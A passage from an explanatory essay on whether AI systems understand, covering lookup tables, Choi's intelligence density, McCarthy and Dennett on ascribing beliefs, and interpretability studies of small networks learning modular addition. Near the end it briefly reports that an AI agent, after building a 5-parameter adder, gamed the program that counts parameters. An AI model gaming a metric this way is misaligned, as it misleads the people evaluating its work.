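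A tester can also use a random sample to learn about inputs that nobody tries. Shieber supposes that a system has a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. Say a tester picks 1,000 sequences at random, and the system replies sensibly to more than three-quarters of them. Shieber calculates that a system below the one-half standard would have about a 1 in $10^{27}$ chance of doing this. A table that covered half of all possible sequences would still be impossibly large.

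The same reasoning applies to the 57-parameter adder, which reportedly added 10,000 random pairs correctly. A system that had stored the answers to half of all pairs, and no others, would have less than a 1 in $10^{3000}$ chance of a perfect score, but a system that failed on one pair in 10,000 would have about a 37% chance. A perfect score on random sums is therefore very good evidence against a partial table, but rather weak evidence that a method never fails. Also testing awkward cases, such as sums with a long chain of carries, helps to find rare failures.

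A system that looks up stored answers can even score higher than one that works them out. Chen and colleagues suppose that LOOK-UP, which stores observations of how far an object fell in various times, gets 83% of a test right, while EQUATION, which calculates the distance from $d = \frac{1}{2}gt^2$, gets 76%. EQUATION can do worse on the times in the table because its formula ignores air resistance, which affected the stored observations. But only EQUATION can give a distance for a time that isn't in the table.

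What this says about understanding depends on the account:

- On a model-based account, EQUATION does better whatever the scores, because it represents how distance depends on time.
- On an ability-based account, LOOK-UP does better if understanding just is the score on this test, but EQUATION does better if the ability has to cover new times.
- With a history requirement, LOOK-UP could have some understanding of a narrow target if its entries came from real measurements. Chen and colleagues don't say where EQUATION came from, but they take its success as evidence that real measurements helped to shape it, perhaps indirectly.
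- A requirement about experience gives no ready verdict on either program.

A simple rule can improve LOOK-UP slightly by taking the value halfway between two entries. If the table lists 19.6 metres for 2 seconds and 44.1 metres for 3 seconds, the program now gives 31.9 metres for 2.5 seconds, close to EQUATION's 30.6. It is no longer just a table, since it works out an answer from two stored ones, but it still contains nothing like the law of falling objects. If the table ends at 3 seconds, the rule can't produce an answer for 10 seconds.

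How much a correct answer shows depends on how new the input is. Chen and colleagues distinguish between fresh examples from the same source as the training data and examples of a different kind, such as a familiar object seen from an unusual angle. Success on the first kind shows that the system can go beyond what it has stored, but perhaps not very far.

New *outputs* are even weaker evidence. An n-gram model picks each word or symbol based on what usually followed the previous few in its training text. It can easily write a sentence that nobody has written before. But Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that an n-gram model with a fixed n can't add two arbitrary integers. If the numbers are long enough, the digits it needs are too far back for it to use.

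Neither a wrong answer nor a missing one proves that a system is a lookup table. People who understand addition also make mistakes, and a ten-digit adder may have no room in its input for an eleventh digit. In that case, we learn more by asking what changes would let it accept longer numbers.

### Seeing how the size grows

A table for adding two n-digit numbers has $10^{2n}$ entries, so one more digit makes it 100 times larger. Book B would need at most another page to cover lists of any length. Kang-Sin Choi's preprint *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* turns this difference into a number, which it calls intelligence density:

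$$\mathcal{I}(S) = \frac{\log_2 N(S)}{C(S)}$$

Here $C$ is the system's description length, the number of bits needed to specify its program and data. $N$ is the number of independent outputs it can give to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if having one hardly shortens the shortest program that produces the other.

Choi works out the density for several systems:

| System | N | C in bits | Density | As the task grows |
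|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | At most 1 | More than 0 | About 0 | Stays near 0 |
| 10 by 10 multiplication table | 100 | About 700 | About 0.01 | Falls towards 0 |
| XOR gate | 2 | About 4 | 0.25 | Task is fixed |
| Circuit for adding two n-bit numbers | $2^{2n}$ | Proportional to n | Constant | Stays constant |
| Method for multiplying two n-digit numbers | $10^{2n}$ | About 800 | $6.6n/800$ | Grows without limit |

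(An XOR gate is a tiny circuit that outputs 1 if its two input bits differ and 0 if they are the same.)

Choi defines a system as *knowing* a domain if $N$ grows without limit as the domain grows while $C$ stays fixed. The multiplication method is the only system in the table that meets this definition.

The density at any one size means very little. For single digits, the multiplication method has a density of about 0.008, slightly lower than the table's, because it contains the same table plus about 100 bits of rules. Its density doesn't exceed the XOR gate's until the numbers have 31 digits. Choi accepts this and relies on how the density changes with size.

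Some of Choi's arithmetic is loose, but this is harmless because it doesn't change which densities rise and which fall. Choi gives a 100 by 100 table a density of 0.00005, but the stated $N$ and $C$ give about 0.0002. Choi also counts outputs for the XOR gate but pairs of inputs for the adder and the multiplication method. If we counted input pairs for the gate too, its density would double to 0.5.

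### Problems with the measure

Choi concludes that an adder circuit of fixed width doesn't know addition, even if it never makes a mistake, because an 8-bit adder can't add 9-bit numbers until somebody gives it more hardware. But a common design for these circuits repeats one small part, once for each bit. We could describe the whole circuit as "n copies of this part", which would hardly get longer as n grew. If we measured the circuit by the length of that description, its density would rise without limit. So whether it counts as knowing addition depends on whether we count its parts or measure the length of its description.

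It also depends on what we count as part of the system. Choi describes a man who can only add single digits with a carry but has a scratchpad, and says the man knows multiplication because he can repeat his one rule for as long as necessary. The scratchpad and the pattern of repetition count as outside him. If we allow the man this help, we could also allow it to a one-bit adder, with a clerk who feeds it each column and notes the carry. Elsewhere Choi says that $C$ has to include whatever drives the repetition, which would count against both the man and the adder.

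Levesque is more generous. He points out that Book B strictly covers only lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. We say, as a "courtesy", that its user can add, because we see how easily the book could be extended. A circuit made of repeated parts seems to merit the same courtesy, but a lookup table doesn't, because its existing entries don't help us fill in new ones.

Choi accepts that density is relative to a domain and a level of description. For example, storing a network's weights in 16 bits each instead of 32 doubles its density but doesn't affect whether the density grows. The choice of domain matters more because it can affect whether density grows. If the task for the postcard of single-digit sums is to answer a list of n such sums, there are $100^n$ possible lists but the postcard never gets longer, so its density grows without limit and it apparently counts as knowing the domain. Choi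 could reply that a longer list only repeats the same small task. That sounds right, but we would then need a way to tell a larger task from a repeated one, and the formula doesn't provide one.

The measure is inconclusive for a network with a fixed set of inputs. For example, a network that accepts only two single digits and outputs their sum has 100 possible inputs, so there is no n to increase. By analogy with the XOR gate, we would say that it computes without knowing, whether it had memorized 100 separate answers or found one rule that covers them all. The measure would therefore not distinguish these two cases, which is what we wanted it to do.

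New inputs can help here if the people who trained the network held some back. If it saw 70 of the 100 sums in training and gets the other 30 right, it can't have stored those 30 answers. But if it saw all 100, there are no new inputs to try, and 100 answers are few enough that it could have stored them all. Someone then has to look inside the network to find out how it gets its answers.

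## Whether calling it understanding helps to explain or predict the system

Someone who has traced every step of a small network may learn nothing new from hearing that it understands addition, just as someone who knows how a submarine moves may learn nothing new from hearing that it swims, to use Dijkstra's example. A mental description can be true of a simple system without helping anyone explain or predict what it does.

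In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy distinguishes between when it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine and when it is useful. He thinks it is legitimate if the ascription gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand how the machine is built, what it did or will do, or how to repair or improve it. He adds that ascribing beliefs is most straightforward for machines whose workings we know thoroughly, but most useful for things we know very little about.

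McCarthy argues that it can be useful to talk about a program's beliefs even when we have the whole program, because we usually can't observe its state at a given moment, and simulating it together with its surroundings might be a billion times too slow. In his example, an operating system refuses to run a user's program, perhaps because it believes that the program has just run or that the user has used up his quota. An engineer can often test these guesses without knowing much about the code.

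### McCarthy's thermostat

McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. He says the thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and that its one goal is for the room to be OK. He ascribes no beliefs to it about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or its own beliefs.

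He admits that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to thermostats to study them. He starts with a thermostat because its simplicity makes it clearer what ascribing a belief involves, and partly to provoke people who think such talk is just sloppy.

McCarthy still wants the ascribed beliefs to be reasonably consistent, to change sensibly as the system's state changes, and to lead to actions that serve the system's goals. If two sets of beliefs account for the same behaviour and one contains the other, he prefers the smaller, so a stone that doesn't change or do anything gets no beliefs. He also finds it hard to ascribe beliefs to a car, which is far more complex than a thermostat, so complexity isn't what matters here.

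McCarthy allows that the thermostat may believe the room is too cold, but he sees no need to say that it understands the concept "too cold", because the sentence and its parts belong to our language and not to the thermostat's. He finds understanding a difficult notion, partly because it is hard to say what someone understands. He suggests that it involves knowing a collection of facts, including general laws from which one can deduce the answers to questions. A system with three beliefs about one room knows no such laws, so understanding may require more than belief does.

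### Dennett's stances and the lectern

For McCarthy, a belief can be legitimate without being much use. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, ties the two together by making success at prediction the test of whether a system has beliefs at all. He describes three ways to predict what something will do:

- From the *physical stance*, we use what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. A cook does this when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner.
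- From the *design stance*, we assume that the thing will work as its design requires. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it, though this won't help if someone has pumped the clock full of liquid helium.
- From the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on them.

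The intentional stance works on people almost all the time. Dennett also applies it to clams, chess computers and apple trees. For places with late spring storms, he recommends apple varieties that he describes as cautious about concluding that it is spring. He claims that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively with this stance is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

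The lectern in his lecture room is an apparent counterexample. Suppose it believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational lectern with that belief and desire would stay where it is, which is what the lectern does.

Dennett answers that the intentional stance gives us no power to predict the lectern's behavior that we didn't already have. We knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we made up a belief and a desire to fit. Other invented mental states would have fit just as well.

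This answer seems to make belief depend on who is doing the predicting. An engineer can predict a thermostat without mentioning beliefs, and the philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that sufficiently clever Martians could predict us from physics alone. Dennett replies that we can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact. In his example, the Martians predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. But many other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed a real pattern.

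The reply works for the stockbroker, but it doesn't show that every pattern the Martians could miss is a pattern of beliefs. Many different strips and circuits would switch on the same heater. Someone who described only the metal would miss that too, but a description of the thermostat's design is enough to capture it without mentioning beliefs.

### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett tries to say more exactly when a pattern is real. He prints pictures made of 900 black or white dots, each showing five black bars with some dots changed at random. The simplest way to send a picture is to list the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. A shorter message describes the bars and then lists the exceptions. If nine dots are wrong, the list of exceptions takes about 90 bits, because 10 bits can identify any one of the 900 dots.

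Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has thought of it. In his example of bars made of dots, when a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing the exceptions would take about 2,250 bits. A more efficient code needs only about 730, which is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, so the bars are still real. When half the dots are wrong, the bars no longer help shorten the description at all.

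A description in terms of beliefs could be worth having even if a more detailed one would make fewer mistakes. Dennett gives the analogy of two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern with many errors, and Brown uses a complicated one with few. Jones's pattern takes less work to use, so he can make up for his errors by placing more bets. Both can get rich, and there may be nothing that makes one of them right and the other wrong.

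The lectern passes this test, though, if the test is taken literally. A film of it standing in a room all day contains an enormous number of dots, and saying "it wants to stay where it is" makes it unnecessary to list most of them. But so does saying "it stays where it is", which is shorter. A mental description therefore has to improve on the best alternative description, not just on the list of dots.

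### Three comparisons

With $T$ for the temperature of the room and $S$ for the set temperature, the design rule for McCarthy's thermostat fits on one line:

$$T \le S-1:\ \text{heat on};\qquad T \ge S+1:\ \text{heat off};\qquad \text{otherwise: no change.}$$

The mental description says that the thermostat wants the room to be OK, has one of three beliefs about it, and does what it thinks will achieve its goal. To get a prediction from this, we also have to assume that the thermostat takes the heater to warm the room, which isn't one of the three beliefs. Both descriptions then apply to the same situations:

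| Situation | Design rule | Beliefs and goal | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room is three degrees too cold | Heat on | Heat on | Heat on |
| A candle warms the thermostat in a cold room | Heat off | Heat off, if it now believes the room is too hot | Heat off |
| The heater has failed and the room stays cold | Keeps signalling for heat | Tries something else | Keeps signalling for heat |

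The thermostat's supposed beliefs add nothing to the first prediction. In the candle case, we need the design rule to know what the thermostat believes. The mental description adds a prediction of its own only in the last case, and that prediction is false. We could repair the description by saying that the thermostat can't tell whether the heater works and knows of nothing else to try, but every such repair brings the description closer to the design rule.

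McCarthy himself says that ascribing beliefs is of only "modest intellectual benefit" here. He finds it more helpful with the heating in his house, which has several thermostats. When it was too hot upstairs, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. In fact, a controller had *tried* to shut off the hot water but *couldn't*, because a valve was stuck. This is a natural way to look for a fault, but asking which sensor was wrong or whether something was stuck would probably have led the plumber to the same valve.

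McCarthy also points out that thermostats measure temperature in many different ways, while their beliefs stay the same. But so does their design rule. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition" that helps here. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different things it senses. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, but "It wants food and does what it thinks will provide some" does. For a thermostat, one rule about temperature already covers every case, so the mental explanation has nothing left to unify.

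Attributing desires works less well for a rock. A rock stays where it is unless something moves it. If we said that it wanted to stay, we would wrongly expect it to resist a kick or to come back afterwards. If it rolls down a slope, we can say that it now wants to reach the bottom, and if it stops in a hollow halfway down, we can say that it wanted to be there. Like the labels in Putnam's proof, each desire fits because we chose it after the event, and none of them helps us predict where the rock will be tomorrow.

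The chess program is the first case in which the mental description clearly helps. A typical older program also has a short design rule: look a certain number of moves ahead, score the positions, and choose the move that leads to the best score the opponent can't prevent. But to predict a move from this rule, we would have to carry out the search, which may cover millions of positions. From the intentional stance, Dennett can say straight away that the computer won't take your knight, because it knows it would then lose its rook. He says in *Real Patterns* that the stance can usually rule out about 90% of the legal moves. This gives $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, bits of information about each move.

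Dennett gives a more dramatic example of the work saved, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, a pattern on the grid could be a computer that plays chess against itself, though it might need about $10^{13}$ cells. Someone could predict the next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. It would take far less work to figure out how the cells represent the board and then look for White's best move.

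The intentional stance mainly saves calculation, which is not quite the kind of saving that Dennett's dots illustrate. The starting position of the cells and the one rule determine everything that happens on the grid, so they are already a complete description, and a short one compared with a record of every step. The saving in calculation is probably why the stance helps with the chess program and not with the thermostat, whose rule anyone can apply in her head.

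Which mental description we use matters even for the chess program. McCarthy thought that the programs of the 1970s had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general. None of them could represent that Black has a weak pawn and that White might cramp Black's position by putting pressure on it. Someone who said that such a program understood chess would have wrongly expected it to plan around the weak pawn. But saying that it wanted to win and saw the threat to its rook gave good predictions about the same program.

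For the 57-parameter adder, "it outputs the sum" predicts every answer it reportedly gave in testing. "It understands addition" seems to imply more, such as that the adder could find the mistake in someone else's sum. But the adder cannot take such a question as input, so the extra predictions are either false or impossible to test. "It outputs the sum" is useful because it replaces up to $10^{20}$ separate predictions, but it belongs to the design stance and works equally well for a complete lookup table.

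### Whether this makes belief too cheap

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle quotes McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs and treats it as almost self-refuting. If it is right, he argues, a piece of metal on the wall has beliefs in the same sense as our spouses and children do, and so do the telephone and the light switch. Searle thinks that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that any theory that denies this is wrong. In later work he contrasts real mentality with "as if" mentality, such as that of a dry lawn, which behaves as if it were thirsty although nobody thinks it feels thirst.

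McCarthy's paper came out before Searle's, but it contains part of an answer to it. On his account, it takes little to have a belief, but the stone and the car still don't qualify. He also ascribes mental qualities one at a time, and he refuses to argue with people who say a machine can't have one without having some other. So he can say the thermostat has a belief without saying it has a mind like a child's.

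This doesn't answer the complaint about "the same sense", and McCarthy's own definition makes that complaint harder to answer. He counts an ascription as legitimate if it gives the same information about the machine as about a person. If we hear that a woman believes the room is too cold, we learn that she may put on a jumper, complain, or say yes if asked whether she is cold, whereas with a thermostat we learn that a switch has closed. McCarthy could say that in both cases cold produces a state that leads to an attempt to warm the room, but that is a small part of what we learn about the woman.

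Dennett mostly declines to sort real believers from "as if" ones, because he thinks the job would either never end or end with an arbitrary decision. He admits that his examples range from serious ascriptions to "outright frauds". In one example, an electrician told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best, which helped Dennett protect his water pump. He argues that the intentional stance works a little even in the worst cases, and that this needs explaining.

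Dennett then agrees that the thermostat's beliefs are very thin. It has no concept of heat or a boiler, so the most we can say is that it believes some A is too F. With different connections, the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He next imagines giving it an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to connect the machine to a tank or a train and have it still work, and more natural to say that its states are about heat and this room. He says there is "no magic moment" at which it starts to represent the world.

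As with the program that McDermott's compiler turned into a table, the lack of a sharp line doesn't show that the two ends are alike, and Dennett doesn't claim that they are. He says the differences are so great that understanding a simple system tells us very little about a person. This makes his position on the actual thermostat more moderate than it sounds. Searle could accept everything Dennett says about the thermostat's behaviour and still object that a system doesn't have a belief just because we can predict it as if it did. No further prediction would settle that dispute. If understanding requires experience, or causal powers like a brain's, successful prediction doesn't show that a system understands.

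### Formal versions of the test

The lectern shows how much depends on comparing the right descriptions. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make the comparison mathematical. They describe a *device* directly by the output it gives for each input, and an *agent* by the function it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability, for a particular observer, that the system is one or the other. If $b$ is the observed behaviour,

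$$\frac{P(\text{agent}\mid b)}{P(\text{device}\mid b)}=\frac{P(b\mid\text{agent})}{P(b\mid\text{device})}\times\frac{P(\text{agent})}{P(\text{device})}.$$

Orseau and colleagues illustrate the method with an object that moves around a small grid. Suppose such an object always takes a shortest route to a lamp, wherever we put the two of them. On a grid of 100 squares, there are 9,900 ways to place them on different squares, so a complete device description needs 9,900 entries. "It tries to reach the lamp" describes the same behaviour in a few words. If we consider longer descriptions less likely from the start, we will favour the agent description. A thermostat's device description has only three entries, so we would gain little or nothing by adding a goal.

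Suppose the object never moves. A device that always stays still would certainly behave this way, and so would an agent that wants to be where it is. The first fraction on the right is therefore 1, and the lectern's behaviour doesn't change the observer's odds. Her answer depends on what she assumed about lecterns beforehand. McCarthy's preference for fewer beliefs is one such assumption.

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021) deals with beliefs instead of goals. It starts with an *interpretation map*, a function $\psi$ that assigns a belief about some hidden fact to each physical state of a machine. The belief is a probability distribution. When the machine receives new data $s$ and goes from state $x$ to state $x'$, the new belief has to be the one that Bayes' rule would give. In the simplest case,

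$$\psi(x') = \psi(x)\ \text{updated on}\ s.$$

A counter that goes up by one for heads and down by one for tails can meet this condition. Suppose someone is tossing one of two coins, the first of which lands heads two-thirds of the time and the second one-third of the time. If we read a count of $k$ as odds of $2^k$ to 1 that it is the first coin, each head adds one to the count and so doubles the odds, as it should. We can therefore treat the counter as a reasoner with beliefs about the coin.

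But if one coin lands heads three-quarters of the time and the other one-quarter, we can read the same count as odds of $3^k$ to 1, and the interpretation still works. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* therefore uses the word "reasoner" for a machine together with a chosen interpretation, and accepts that this involves some choice. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) uses a related, non-probabilistic kind of interpretation, and likewise says that a system generally has many interpretations and that the observer chooses among them.

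A rock passes this test too easily. We can interpret every state of the rock as complete certainty that Napoleon won at Waterloo. Bayes' rule never reduces complete certainty unless the believer observes something she thought impossible. If we also interpret the rock as considering every knock and change of temperature possible, its "belief" updates correctly whatever happens to it. Satisfying the equation shows that an interpretation is consistent, but we still need a separate reason to think the interpretation is worth having.

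The choice of interpretation matters less for complicated systems. McCarthy compares ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram, where two different solutions almost never turn up unless the text is very short. His draft *Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for AI* (1988) includes a formula of Claude Shannon's for how much text is enough:

$$U = \frac{\log_2 K}{R}$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible keys and $R$ is the redundancy of the language in bits per letter. If each letter of the alphabet stands for another, there are about $4 \times 10^{26}$ keys. English has a redundancy of about 3.2 bits per letter, so roughly 28 letters should be enough to determine the solution. Nobody has a comparable figure for beliefs, but the comparison explains why people's behaviour allows so few rival interpretations, and why the behaviour of a thermostat with three states, like a very short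 cryptogram, can be interpreted as being about a room, a tank or a train.

### Mental names for parts of a program

Programmers can also make a mental description look useful by using it to name part of a program. Drew McDermott criticised this habit in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces a passage from an article by Melanie Mitchell in which McDermott complains about researchers who call the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". Researchers who do this assume what they were supposed to show, and may mislead themselves most of all. McDermott recommends calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding. According to Ireson-Paine's *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, McDermott admits to making all three of the mistakes his paper ridicules.

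*Truly Part of You* describes Drew McDermott's example of a program that stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking a node called HAPPINESS to a node called STATE-OF-MIND. There is nothing inside the HAPPINESS node. If we rename the other node G1073, the program records only that happiness is a G1073, which looks much less impressive. The program still works exactly as before, so the renaming removes only the meaning that readers gave the old name.

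Dennett does much the same to the thermostat when he replaces "the room is too cold" with "the A is too F". We can also try it on the small adder, in which Zarechnev and Claude say two units detect carries. If we call one of them G17, we can still feed in sums and check whether it responds when a column, together with any carry from the column before, reaches ten. If it does, and if changing it changes the next digit as a carry should, then calling it a carry detector is justified. To be justified, the name "UNDERSTAND" would likewise have to imply something about the program that we could check without relying on the word. A meaningless name doesn't count against a system either, since people can add even though nobody has labelled the neurons they use to do it.

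## What can be found inside a small neural network

To check a name such as "carry detector", someone has to know what the parts of a network do. With a small enough network, this takes a minute. XOR is the rule that gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same, and a network can compute it with three units. Each unit "fires", meaning that it outputs 1, if its condition holds, and otherwise outputs 0:

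- hidden unit $h_1$ fires if $x+y>0.5$
- hidden unit $h_2$ fires if $x+y>1.5$
- the output unit fires if $h_1-h_2>0.5$

| x | y | x + y | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

So $h_1$ fires if at least one input is on, $h_2$ fires if both are, and the output unit fires if at least one is on but not both.

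The table already gives the output for all four pairs of bits, so saying that the network "understands XOR" predicts nothing more. The table doesn't show how the network produces those outputs, but its inner workings do. It adds its two inputs and checks whether the total is near one, without ever comparing them. If we feed in 0.6 and 0.6, the output is 1 even though the inputs are equal, because their total lies between the two thresholds. If we connect a third input to both hidden units, the output is 1 only when exactly one of the three is on, whereas applying XOR twice also gives 1 when all three are on. It would be more accurate to say that the network detects whether exactly one input is on, which is the same as XOR when there are only two bits.

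A person chose the thresholds, so nobody had to discover what the units do. When training sets the weights, someone has to work that out afterwards.

### A late jump in accuracy

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and we subtract 113 from any sum of 113 or more. It is a convenient test for networks because there are finitely many sums, and researchers can withhold some of them from training.

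In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues gave small transformers part of the table for an operation of this kind and tested them on the missing entries, a task they compare to solving a Sudoku. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. In one run, a network trained on half the table for division modulo 97. It got almost all of its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but it showed very little sign of getting the others right until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to do about as well on them. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalization "grokking".

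For most of that run, the network would have looked to a tester like a partial lookup table. Networks trained on the operation $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97 never got past this stage. They failed on the missing entries even after training on up to 95% of the table, and Power and colleagues say the networks had effectively just memorized their examples. So even if we know that a system is a trained neural network, we can't tell whether it looks up its answers.

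### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) looked inside a one-layer transformer they had trained on addition modulo 113. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them, about 3,830. It soon got these right, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it rose to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement is called grokking. The network can't have stored the answers to the remaining sums, almost 9,000 of them, because it never saw them in training.

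Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers on circles and adds their angles. On one of these circles, each step from a number to the next is 14/113 of a full turn. The sum 100 + 50 then works as follows:

1. Find the position of each number. A hundred steps come to 1,400/113 of a turn, which is 12 full turns and 44/113 left over. Fifty steps leave 22/113.
2. Add the angles, which gives 66/113 of a turn.
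3. Compare this with the position of every possible answer from 0 to 112. Each answer scores the cosine of the angle between the two positions, so an exact match scores 1 and anything else scores less.

The answer 37 sits at exactly 66/113 of a turn and scores 1. It is the correct answer, since 150 − 113 = 37. The network needs no separate step to subtract 113, because a full turn leads back to the same place. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), which sorts machine understanding into tiers, contrasts this method with a slide rule, where the numbers lie along a line.

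The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine. To add two angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$, it therefore needs the formulas

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta,\qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

One circle isn't enough in practice. The answer 45 sits at 65/113 of a turn, so close to 37 that it scores 0.998. The network gets around this by using five circles, on which a step is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 113ths of a turn, and adding up the scores. If we count all five equally, three of the possible answers to 100 + 50 score as follows:

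| Answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

### Evidence for the method

A weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. This could still be a coincidence, so Nanda and colleagues also used *ablations*, removing or replacing parts of the network's calculation to see how the error changes. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores clearly increased the error, and removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 hidden units with formulas in sines and cosines raised the error by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

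Nanda and colleagues then applied the same tools to copies of the network saved during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized its examples. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the circle method gradually formed, but the network still did badly on new sums. Its accuracy on new sums jumped after that, while training was removing the memorized answers. They attribute this to weight decay, a training rule that keeps pushing all the weights towards zero, because the circle method needs less weight than memorization. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the same account of the jump.

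So for several thousand passes the network contained both stored answers and a method for working them out. A poor score on new sums therefore doesn't show that a network lacks a general method, because memorized answers may be interfering with it.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues showed that the hidden units produce the sines and cosines of the sum, but did not explain how. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same method in a recurrent network, which has a quite different design, and confirms, by changing the weights, that the frequencies matter. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a network's random starting weights determine which frequencies it ends up using.

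It can also be unclear which operation a network understands. Power and colleagues note that their networks can't distinguish addition modulo $p-1$ from multiplication modulo a prime $p$ (leaving out zero). For example, if we rename the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 as 1, 2, 4, 3, every sum modulo 4 becomes a correct product modulo 5. The sum 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 2 × 4 = 8, which is 3 modulo 5. If a network were trained on this table as bare symbols, we would have no more reason to say it understands addition than multiplication. Dennett makes a similar point when he says that the thermostat believes only that some A is too F. We can say that the network has the structure the two operations share, or we can include in S the people who decide what the symbols stand for.

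### A network bigger than its table

Seven bits are enough to pick out one of 113 numbers, so a complete table for addition modulo 113 takes 12,769 × 7 = 89,383 bits. The design that Nanda and colleagues describe has about 226,700 weights. The two matrices of the hidden layer contain 131,072 of them, the attention step contains 65,536, and nearly all the rest turn symbols into vectors and back. At 32 bits per weight, the network takes up about 7.25 million bits, or roughly 80 times as much as the table. Even at one bit per weight it would be more than twice as large. (The same is true on a tiny scale of the XOR network, which needs several weights and thresholds to replace a table of four bits.)

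We could rule out a table for the 57-parameter adder by counting entries, but not for this network, which has room for every answer many times over. On size alone, we might have guessed that it was a table. We know that it works out its answers because it correctly answered sums it had never seen, and because of what Nanda and colleagues found inside it.

The extra size is probably due more to training than to addition. Papailiopoulos notes that hand-coded entries in his contest can be much smaller than trained ones because training doesn't have to find them. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI agent that designed a transformer with only 5 parameters in eight minutes, for about a dollar. The transformer correctly added all 10,010 test pairs of ten-digit numbers. The contest's parameter counts leave out the fixed signals that mark each digit's position and the information carried by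 the design itself. In its next session, the agent gamed the program that counts parameters. Choi's density has the same problem of what to count, because the five-circle formula is a far shorter description than a list of 226,700 weights.

### Clocks and pizzas

Two networks may reach the same answers in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on addition modulo 59. They call adding the angles the Clock method. In a transformer with fixed attention, they found what looked like a different method, which they call Pizza.

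The Pizza method adds two numbers by averaging their positions on a circle. On an ordinary clock face, 2 and 4 add up to 6, and the point halfway between them lies in the direction of 3. So does the point halfway between 1 and 5. The numbers 8 and 10 also make 6, since 18 − 12 = 6, and their halfway point lies in the direction of 9. All of these points are on the line from 3 to 9, and every other sum has its own line. A network can therefore find the sum by checking which line the halfway point is nearest to. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

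This method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On the clock, 12 and 6 add up to 6 while 1 and 7 add up to 8, but both halfway points are at the centre, where all the lines cross. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The network needs more circles, with the numbers in a different order, to get these pairs right.

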